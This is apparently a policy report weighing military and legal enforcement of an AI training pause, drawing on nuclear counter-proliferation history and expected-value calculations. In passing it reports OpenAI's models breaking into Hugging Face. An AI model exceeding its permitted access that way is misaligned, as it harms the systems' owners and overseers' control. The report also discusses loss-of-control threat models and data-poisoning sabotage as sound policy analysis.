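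A state could agree to measures less violent than bombing. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside data centres that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. They also suggest chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. With either measure, each side would have consented to a specific act. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow a state's orders except where these would breach a chosen treaty. Such agents might refuse to help with a banned training run, though a government determined to cheat could build agents without this limit.

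### Sanctions, countermeasures and sabotage

A state may take unfriendly steps against a holdout, such as refusing to sell it chips, unless a treaty requires the sale. It may sometimes go further and take a countermeasure, which means suspending a duty it owes the other state, such as a promise of low tariffs. A countermeasure must respond to an unlawful act by that state, be proportionate, and aim to make that state comply with its legal obligations. It may never involve force.

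A member that broke a joint pause would have acted unlawfully, so the others could respond with countermeasures. A state that never joined would not be bound by the pause, but the coalition could argue that every state has a duty not to let activities on its territory seriously harm others. An arbitration tribunal recognized this duty in 1941, in a case about fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farms in Washington state. Countermeasures against an outsider might also be lawful if the coalition convinced other governments that the danger from AI training was real and that such training broke this duty.

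The table shows how the rules would probably apply without Council authorisation.

| Measure | Against a member that breaks the pause | Against a state that never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Lawful unless a treaty requires the sale | The same |
| Suspending a trade treaty | Lawful if proportionate | Doubtful, unless the training broke another duty |
| Corrupting training data | Probably not force, and possibly a lawful countermeasure | Probably not force, but possibly unlawful interference |
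| Destroying chips by cyberattack | Probably unlawful force, unless its consent counts | Probably unlawful force |
| Airstrike | Unlawful unless its consent counts or it is self-defence | Unlawful unless it is self-defence |

Whether cyber sabotage is legal depends on the operation. Corn and Jensen think that poisoning the data used to train China's models would probably not amount to force. Many people argue that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but no state has said so. Sabotage that falls short of force can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other has the right to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen consider the saboteur's purpose crucial. Corrupting data to dictate China's actions might be unlawful coercion, while a carefully designed operation to slow its progress might break no rule.

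Sabotage meant to enforce a pause would be an attempt to dictate China's actions. MAIM also depends on rivals knowing what the threat is for, which makes it harder to deny the intent to coerce. A secret operation that did the same damage might be easier to defend legally.

### The legal debate in 2026

International lawyers wrote a good deal about AI in 2026, but much of it concerned regulation or how armed forces use AI. In September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argued that warnings from AI company leaders demanded urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under Obama. Two months later, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued that states could constrain frontier development in ways that others could verify and audit. If that is right, the case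 for force is weaker, because force is supposed to be a last resort.

*The Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality*, published in the US Naval War College's law journal, examines AI systems that inform decisions to start a war. Scholars have paid less attention to these decisions, according to the article. This could matter for enforcing a pause because intelligence agencies might use AI to identify suspicious data centres, and a government that attacked the wrong one could hardly excuse the attack by blaming the software.

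*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, published in October on the blog Future of Citizenship, addressed how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Governments have shown no sign yet of wanting to widen the right of self-defence for this purpose.

### A rule that every state could use

Without a clear case of self-defence, the United States would have no clear legal authority to bomb a Chinese data centre or attack a close ally of China or Russia. The United States could veto any Security Council resolution condemning such an attack, so the law would not prevent one. But the legal doubts would still matter to allies deciding whether to lend bases, share intelligence or join sanctions.

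Supporters of enforcement might accept an unlawful attack if they thought it would prevent extinction. Changing the law to permit such attacks would be riskier, because every state could then use the new rule. China, Russia or Iran could call an American training run an imminent armed attack.

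## What past attempts to stop weapons programmes by force achieved

No state has yet attacked another to stop it from training an AI model. The best evidence on coercive enforcement comes from nuclear weapons, because states have tried to stop each other's nuclear programmes by force since the Second World War.

### The Baruch Plan and Bertrand Russell

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new UN commission, offered to give them up on the conditions set out in *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, and would license and inspect the rest. A dangerous plant run by anyone else would be unlawful, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out its purpose.

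Baruch thought the scheme would fail without punishment. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there was little time for debate. Baruch therefore insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". MIRI's Article XII deals with the same problem by letting each member attack on its own judgement.

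The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan would also have left the Soviet Union without a veto over its own punishment by a UN in which the United States could usually count on a majority. In December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto.

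Softer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counter-proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, including growing mistrust and clashing interests around the world. By their account, even the US administration had lost hope of an agreement by mid-1946.

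The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to impose international control by threatening war. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852* quotes his letter of 5 May 1948, in which he recalled his response to the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan. He had immediately urged the countries that favoured control to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined and allowed inspections. In public he had presented this as a conditional threat, and he had sometimes thought the Soviet Union would probably give way. By May 1948 he no longer expected it to "yield without war". He thought Soviet troops might overrun western Europe, but he still considered the war worth fighting.

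A threat of force does little harm if the other side gives way and is disastrous if it doesn't. Bertrand Russell's view of which the Soviet Union would do changed within three years. He was prepared to accept an enormous war immediately to prevent a later one that might never come. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the nuclear war he feared has not happened, though the world may have been lucky, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Anyone who threatens airstrikes on data centres runs the same risk that the other side won't give way.

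### American plans against China's bomb

One of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what his government considered doing about it. American officials asked the Soviet Union to act with them, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested. In September 1963 Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether China would shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men to sites as distant as Baotou. By December the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a plan for a conventional air attack. They also proposed looking into a nuclear attack, probably because the conventional one needed so many flights.

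In October 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could strike China but China could not strike the United States. He expected China's leaders to stay cautious.

The following April, Johnson finished a study of possible attacks on China's nuclear programme. He thought a successful attack might remove India's and Japan's reasons for building bombs. But the United States might not know where all the targets were, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. Other governments might accept an attack on a country that was openly flouting a worldwide arms control agreement, but Johnson expected China to test a bomb before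 anyone could negotiate one. MIRI's plan is close to this idea of enforcing a worldwide agreement by attack.

American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou. The Baotou plant actually made nuclear fuel components, and the bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou. Johnson thought China might never complete the Lanzhou plant, but it had begun production in January 1964. Even a fully successful raid on Baotou that spring might not have delayed the first test at all.

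On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. The advisers were still willing to consider acting with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador made it clear that he assumed China would have the bomb. China tested one on 16 October, although CIA analysts had not expected a test until after the end of the year. The president was running for election as the peace candidate, so Robert Johnson's analysis may not have been what decided him against an attack.

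China has never used its nuclear weapons, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the first test. Holding back did have a downside, because the Chinese bomb gave India a reason to develop its own, and Pakistan then followed. This outcome still looks much better than a war with China over a plant that American intelligence had misidentified.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq, before it began operating. The raid took less than two minutes. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

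Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the attack on Osiraq caused any substantial delay. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg of plutonium. The CIA estimated that the reactor could make 1 kg a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. Iraq would therefore have needed between seven and a half months and five years to make enough for one bomb, if nobody noticed.

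Somebody would probably have noticed an attempt to divert plutonium from the reactor. French technicians worked there every day, and diverting enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. Once the diversion was noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein freed Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and put him to work on a secret programme. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the secret work continued elsewhere.

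Jeremy Tamsett makes what Reiter considers the best case for the raid. He points out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, and argues that the raid forced it to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter replies that Tamsett overestimates the reactor's output at 25 kg of plutonium a year, far more than even the Israelis estimated, and underestimates Iraq's progress with uranium. By August 1990 Iraq had a working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

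Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, agrees that the raid made Iraq pursue nuclear weapons with much more determination. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she explains that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain know-how, not to make plutonium for weapons. When the Gulf War interrupted the effort that followed the attack, in 1991, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

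Reiter makes a strong case that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. It is harder to know how much the raid changed Saddam's mind, since he had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon and might have expanded the programme anyway. But the programme clearly continued after the raid, until the war over Kuwait and the inspections that followed ended it. One former inspector estimated that if Saddam had waited until 1995 to invade Kuwait, he might have had two bombs by then.

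### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

American planners began the 1991 air campaign against Iraq with two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20 and dismantled much of what the bombing had missed. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. Fuhrmann thinks the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enrichment. So force seems to have been most useful in Iraq when it supported inspectors who could find and check sites on the ground.

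Weapons inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

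Saddam had encouraged the mistake by leaving his intentions unclear, partly to deter Iran. AI companies and governments also have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do, such as attracting investors or impressing rivals, and an intelligence agency might believe them.

Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 after negotiating secretly with the United States and Britain, and this is the one result of the invasion of Iraq that supporters of force can fairly cite. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government publicly concluded that he should have kept the programme.

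### Syria and Stuxnet

The clearest success was Israel's bombing in September 2007 of a reactor at al-Kibar, which Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. Israel had first asked the United States to do it, but President George W. Bush declined because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning. Few governments condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins, denied that there had been a reactor and never rebuilt it. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and Islamic State captured the area around the site in 2014.

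Syria was an easy case, though. It had one important plant, depended on foreign builders and chose to stay silent rather than retaliate. Braut-Hegghammer expects attacks to work best against young programmes like this one, because rebuilding looks too expensive. States partway to making their own nuclear fuel might give up or become more determined. States that have mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and have invested too much to stop. By this reasoning, an attack would be least likely to stop a state that already has a frontier AI industry.

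The Stuxnet cyberattack damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme but did not stop it. The United States and Israel probably created Stuxnet. It infected the control systems of the enrichment plant at Natanz and varied the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges by early 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

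Stuxnet was the least harmful of these attacks, since it killed nobody and did not start a war. But it spread far outside Iran, where other governments and criminals could study it. Iran invested in its own hackers, and American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with attacking US banks.

Under a 2015 deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. Diplomacy removed about 13 times as many centrifuges as Stuxnet broke, although sanctions and the threat of attack helped persuade Iran to negotiate. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme beyond the agreement's limits.

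### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June and dropped its largest bunker-busting bombs on two enrichment plants. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. Israel's central bank governor estimated that it cost the Israeli economy about $6 billion.

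President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. A preliminary American intelligence assessment put the programme's delay at only a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

The latest findings come from Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). The figure for uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons, comes from an EU statement to the IAEA.

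| | Just before the strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants known to be operating | Three | All three destroyed or badly damaged |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440 kg, checked by inspectors | Unaccounted for |
| A further enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June, with an inspection planned for 13 June | Location unknown |
| Inspections | Under way at declared sites | Only at the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter |

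By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of this uranium would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so the missing stock could supply about ten. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the stock probably survived the June 2025 strikes. Iranian officials said in 2025 that the damage had stopped enrichment. If that was true, the strikes achieved something substantial, but inspectors can't check the claim.

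An agreement reached in Cairo in September 2025 was supposed to bring the inspectors back. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran ended it on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier, and an Omani official had said technical talks would continue in Vienna the following week, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Israel's first attack in June 2025 had also come while Iran and the United States were negotiating. A government that sees this happen twice may conclude that talks offer little protection against attack.

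Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were among the targets in the new war too. The war also spread beyond Iran, and Iranian drones hit the Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March. In October the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, was still asking the Security Council for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

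A second campaign followed within nine months of the first, which supporters had credited with destroying the programme. Bombing has reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it has left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's uranium than they did in early June 2025. Which matters more depends on whether Iran is secretly trying to build a bomb, and nobody outside its government can be sure.

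Analysts disagree about whether the 2025 strikes will discourage other countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig, an American strategist, argued that leaders would now expect a secret weapons programme to bring a devastating confrontation with the United States. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes that bombing is a promising approach to arms control. CNAS's *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025) warns that the bombing might encourage proliferation, and notes that most countries that might want a bomb are American allies and partners. The strikes could plausibly deter some countries and encourage others, and a year and a half is too short to tell which effect is stronger.

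### When states attack, and how often it works

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. It finds that a state is more likely to attack when it expects the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, when the two states have a history of violent conflict, and when the target has an authoritarian government. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation doesn't seem to deter attackers.

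That last finding is hard to reconcile with some of the cases. Fuhrmann himself thinks the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994. He also describes India calling off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta at the last minute in the 1980s, partly for fear of condemnation. Fear of the consequences may have stopped several of the most dangerous attacks even if it does not predict attacks across the whole dataset.

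A companion study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that succeeded came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law offers the least support for an attack.

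Sixteen attacks are a small sample, and they are not all independent. Several targeted the same heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, where the Allies followed a failed raid in 1942 with sabotage, heavy bombing and the sinking of a ferry. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and the time of writing, the Israeli raids on Osirak and al-Kibar.

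Attackers also choose easy targets, which raises the historical success rate. Suppose that five of 20 nuclear programmes each depend on a single plant, and an attack on any of them has an 80% chance of causing a long delay. The other 15 are spread over many sites, and an attack on one of them has a 20% chance. If states attacked only the first five, about 80% of attacks would succeed, but an attack on a programme chosen at random would have a 35% chance of success ((5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.2) / 20). The historical rate would be four times the chance of success against a dispersed programme.

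The bias could also run the other way if states attack only the most determined governments, which would rebuild after any attack. But both peacetime strikes hit programmes built around a single plant. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps wrongly predicted that an attack on Iran was unlikely. They also doubted that one would work, because Iran's sites were scattered, some might be secret, and its engineers could rebuild. The missing plant at Isfahan is the kind of problem they described.

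### Nuclear plants and data centres as targets

A frontier data centre is at least as visible as an enrichment plant, and a missile would wreck it more easily than an enrichment plant under a mountain. Iraq's Osirak reactor was also visible, but after losing it, Iraq learned from the Soviet KGB how to disguise and scatter its facilities. A state that lost its biggest data centres could disguise and scatter its remaining chips in the same way.

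The best reason to think an attack on an AI programme could have lasting effects is that replacement supplies are scarce. Iraq did not regain the Osirak reactor because France declined to rebuild it, and Syria had no other supplier to replace North Korea. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips could refuse to replace those it had destroyed, but China makes some of its own, and an attack would give it a strong reason to make more.

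Commercial use makes AI a worse target for force than nuclear programmes were. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI and use it throughout the economy. Unlike the bombing of Osirak, which interrupted no banks or hospitals, bombing a large data centre might interrupt thousands of businesses, including some in the attacker's own country. The target state would also have economic reasons to rebuild, even if it had no military ambitions. Under Baruch's simple rule, any unauthorised plant was proof of guilt, but such a rule is difficult to apply to chips because they have so many legal uses. MIRI attempts to restore a simple rule of this kind by setting a limit of 16 unmonitored H100s.

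Software is much easier to protect from an attack than uranium is. Iran's missing uranium weighs 440 kg and needs special containers, yet inspectors have lost track of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive, so it would probably survive. The owner would still need chips to run it, but far fewer than training required.

AI also moves faster, which affects both how long a delay would last and how much it would matter. The four or five years that Robert Johnson estimated would have been a fairly short reprieve from a Chinese bomb. If superintelligence were two years away, a one-year delay would increase the remaining time by half. Whether the extra year helped would depend on how people used it, and the attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that the target would use it to hide its work.

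One difference between nuclear weapons and AI strengthens the case for using force. Robert Johnson could recommend living with a Chinese bomb because a few bombs would not let China dominate Asia. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little strategic value. They see no obvious point at which AI would stop adding to a state's power. The decision to tolerate China's bomb is therefore weaker evidence that a state could safely tolerate a rival's superintelligence.

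The biggest difference from these past cases is that the states most able to build superintelligence already have nuclear weapons. States have considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed rivals, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but Fuhrmann records only one attempt, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. Every programme that force delayed or destroyed belonged to a state without nuclear weapons. In 1964 the United States decided against attacking China, which did not yet have nuclear weapons and now has at least 600.

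## Whether enforcement would do more harm than competition

The harm from enforcement has to be weighed against what would happen without it, which isn't always an all-out race. A coalition that decides against bombing a state that refuses to pause can still deny it chips, offer it better terms, continue its own pause or resume training. An attack has to be better than the best of these options. Advocates of force usually compare it with an unrestrained race to superintelligence, while opponents usually compare it with ordinary economic and military rivalry. They can therefore disagree about whether to launch an airstrike even when they agree about its dangers.

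### If AI only shifts the balance of power

If the worst that advanced AI can do is make a rival richer and stronger, the case for attacking is weak. States have often lived with that kind of loss, as Britain did when the United States overtook it. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection from Perry World House, doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. A state planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once could never test the plan, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, even a state with an enormous lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so a nuclear power that lost the race would keep its independence.

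Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of stopping the rival's project and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people. Its expected death toll is 200 million. For the attack to be worthwhile, losing the race would have to be as bad as about 670 million deaths (200 million / 0.3), which is several times the combined toll of both world wars. Hardly anyone would consider slower growth or a weaker bargaining position that bad. Someone who expected the winner to impose a permanent worldwide tyranny might think losing was that bad, but Chinese leaders could say the same about an American victory.

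In a report for CNAS, Stokes names five ways AGI could affect the contest between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and the political effects that follow. Only loss of control could ruin both countries regardless of which was ahead, so an official who thinks mainly about the other four will find Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war absurd.

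### If AI could kill everyone

For someone who counts only deaths, an attack is worth its risks if:

chance it stops the project × extinction risk removed × deaths from extinction > chance of nuclear war × deaths from the war

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion. It would prevent more expected deaths than it causes only if stopping the project removes an extinction risk of more than 8.3% (0.1 × 2 / (0.3 × 8)). If the attack has only a 5% chance of success, the threshold rises to 50%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the other assumptions.

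| Chance of nuclear war | Deaths in the war | Risk to be removed, 30% chance of success | Risk to be removed, 5% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 million | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2 billion | 0.8% | 5% |
| 1% | 5 billion | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 50 million | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2 billion | 8.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 5 billion | 21% | Never worthwhile |

Much of the disagreement about using force comes from different estimates of extinction risk. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success, and a resulting war would kill 2 billion people. Someone who thinks a successful attack would remove a 1% risk of extinction should accept at most a 1.2% chance of war. If the risk is 10%, the limit is 12%. If it is 90%, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, any chance of war is acceptable. William Hartung, who called strikes on Chinese data centres extremely reckless, could agree with Yudkowsky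 on every military question and still disagree about bombing.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. They consider that unacceptable and point out that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. This is a good argument for regulating AI at home and for a joint pause, but a weaker one for airstrikes, because a regulator can close a nuclear plant without risking a war.

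An attack also removes only one project's share of that 10%. The project imagined earlier has a 6% chance of killing everyone, which is below the 8.3% threshold. Attacking it would be worthwhile only if the attack had at least a 42% chance of success and nobody else went on to build the same thing.

A strike that only delays a project does less good than one that stops it. If a project carries a 20% risk of extinction and an extra year of safety research would cut that to 17%, a strike that causes a year's delay lowers the risk by three percentage points. The strike would need an 83% chance of causing that delay to be worth a 10% chance of war. Someone who expects an extra year to make a bigger difference, perhaps because alignment research is close to a breakthrough, would accept a lower chance of causing the delay.

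### How bad the war would be

The assumed toll of 2 billion deaths is towards the lower end of the best-known estimates for large nuclear wars. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Most would starve, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, but a war between China and the United States might draw Russia in.

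Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a small nuclear war and expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. If that also held for larger wars, the death toll might be in the hundreds of millions. An exchange of a few warheads could kill far fewer people, which is why the table includes 50 million deaths. Nobody deciding whether to attack would know which of these outcomes they were risking.

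Counting future generations makes extinction much worse than a war that leaves billions of survivors. If future people vastly outnumber those alive now, the harm of each disaster depends mainly on whether it permanently ends humanity's future. If *f* is the chance that a nuclear war would do so, an attack with a 30% chance of success and a 10% chance of starting such a war prevents more harm than it causes only if success would remove an extinction risk of more than 0.1 × *f* / 0.3. That threshold is 0.33% if *f* is 1%, and 3.3% if *f* is 10%. This way of counting therefore favours force unless nuclear war is quite likely to cause a permanent collapse.

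It can also justify almost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point could be worth delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who argued against an indefinite pause in 2023, doubts several of the assumptions behind this, including that painlessly replacing everyone alive today with other people would be no loss. He also stresses what people alive today would lose if AI could have cured their diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. In the main example, an attack that removed a 10% extinction risk would save 240 million lives on average but cause 200 million deaths through war. A delay of 16 months would cancel that net gain of 40 million lives if failed attacks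 also delayed the technology, but it would take nearly four and a half years if only successful attacks did.

 

### Escalation

A strike on Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war that neither government wanted. Some of China's main data-centre hubs are far inland, and Inner Mongolia and Gansu have both data centres and new missile silo fields. American aircraft would probably have to attack radars and air defences on the way. Chinese commanders would then have to guess, within minutes, whether the target was the data centres or their nuclear deterrent. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended.

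Each side could also retaliate in many ways. Delaney lists actions China might take against American AI, from mild to extreme: cyberattacks, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics over a huge area with an electromagnetic pulse. Delaney thinks the extreme options are much less likely than the mild ones. But an attack on American soil would seem less far-fetched if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

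Strikes between nuclear powers can stay limited. In May 2025 India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. But India wasn't trying to take away something that Pakistan's leaders thought would decide their country's future.

Enforcing a long halt might also take many attacks, because the target could rebuild after each one. If each attack carries a 3% chance of nuclear war, ten of them carry a 26% chance (1 − 0.97^10). A government that accepts the first attack because the risk is small should therefore consider how many more it might need.

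### False alarms

When few sites are running banned projects, most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of a single hidden project. If 10 of 1,000 data centres are running banned projects, and inspectors and spies catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 5% of the others, only about 15% of the flagged sites are running banned projects.

If an attack on a guilty site has to remove an extinction risk of 8.3% to be worthwhile, and only 15.4% of flagged sites are guilty, then an attack on a flagged site has to remove a risk of about 54% when the site is guilty (8.3 / 0.154). Bombing every flagged site would destroy about 50 innocent ones and still miss one cheat in ten.

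A second check would help a lot if it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. About 77% of the sites that failed both checks would then be guilty, and the threshold would fall to about 11%. In practice, two agencies looking at the same satellite images may make the same mistake, and a visit by inspectors takes time and needs the holdout's permission. American agencies may also not be ready for this work. Stokes has acknowledged that for decades they haven't organised themselves to obtain technical secrets through espionage, according to 华侨网.

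A coalition with plenty of time probably would not bomb a site on one alarm, as supporters of enforcement could reply. But it would be under pressure to act on weak evidence if it believed a project was weeks from success, and the exception in Article XII of MIRI's draft is for such emergencies.

### Data centres as civilian targets

Armed forces have already begun to treat commercial data centres as targets. About a month after the Iranian attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to *Data Center Warfare*. Iran then declared 18 big technology companies legitimate military targets, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. It wanted to punish the companies and the local organisations that kept their data there, and to threaten further attacks if its demands were not met. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier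 AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more adversaries that want to harm their rivals.

This shows how easily the idea of attacking data centres spreads, even though none of it was about stopping superintelligence. A coalition that bombed data centres for safety reasons would make such attacks look more normal, and the United States has more data centres to lose than any other country.

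It is also hard to hit military AI without hitting civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, observe that the two are closely integrated and often work the same way. Foreign governments may not see a difference either. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. They consistently treated a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

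Few people work in a data centre, so a strike on one might kill fewer people than a strike on an ordinary factory. More could die if hospitals, payments or power grids depended on the machines inside. Even so, civilian deaths would be far fewer than the 200 million expected deaths from a 10% risk of nuclear war. They matter more to whether other countries would support the attack than to the total expected harm.

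### Secrecy and military control

An attack that fails could make the project more dangerous. Iraq hid its nuclear work after losing Osirak, and a government whose data centres had been bombed would have strong reason to move the rest under military control. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face because two companies investigated and OpenAI published the result, but a government running a secret military programme would probably not have disclosed such a break-in.

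Suppose, in the main example, that an attack has a 30% chance of success, that success removes a 10% extinction risk, and that failure makes the project hastier and raises the risk by three percentage points. If we ignore the effect of failure, the attack lowers the risk by 3 points on average (0.3 × 10), which saves 240 million lives and outweighs the 200 million expected deaths from war. If we include it, the average reduction is only 0.9 points (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 3), or 72 million lives, so the attack does more harm than good.

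Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. If a project was going to be reckless and secret anyway, an attack would do less damage to its caution and openness. The objection to an attack is strongest when the holdout still publishes its research and talks to foreign scientists, as many Chinese developers do.

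### Safety as a pretext

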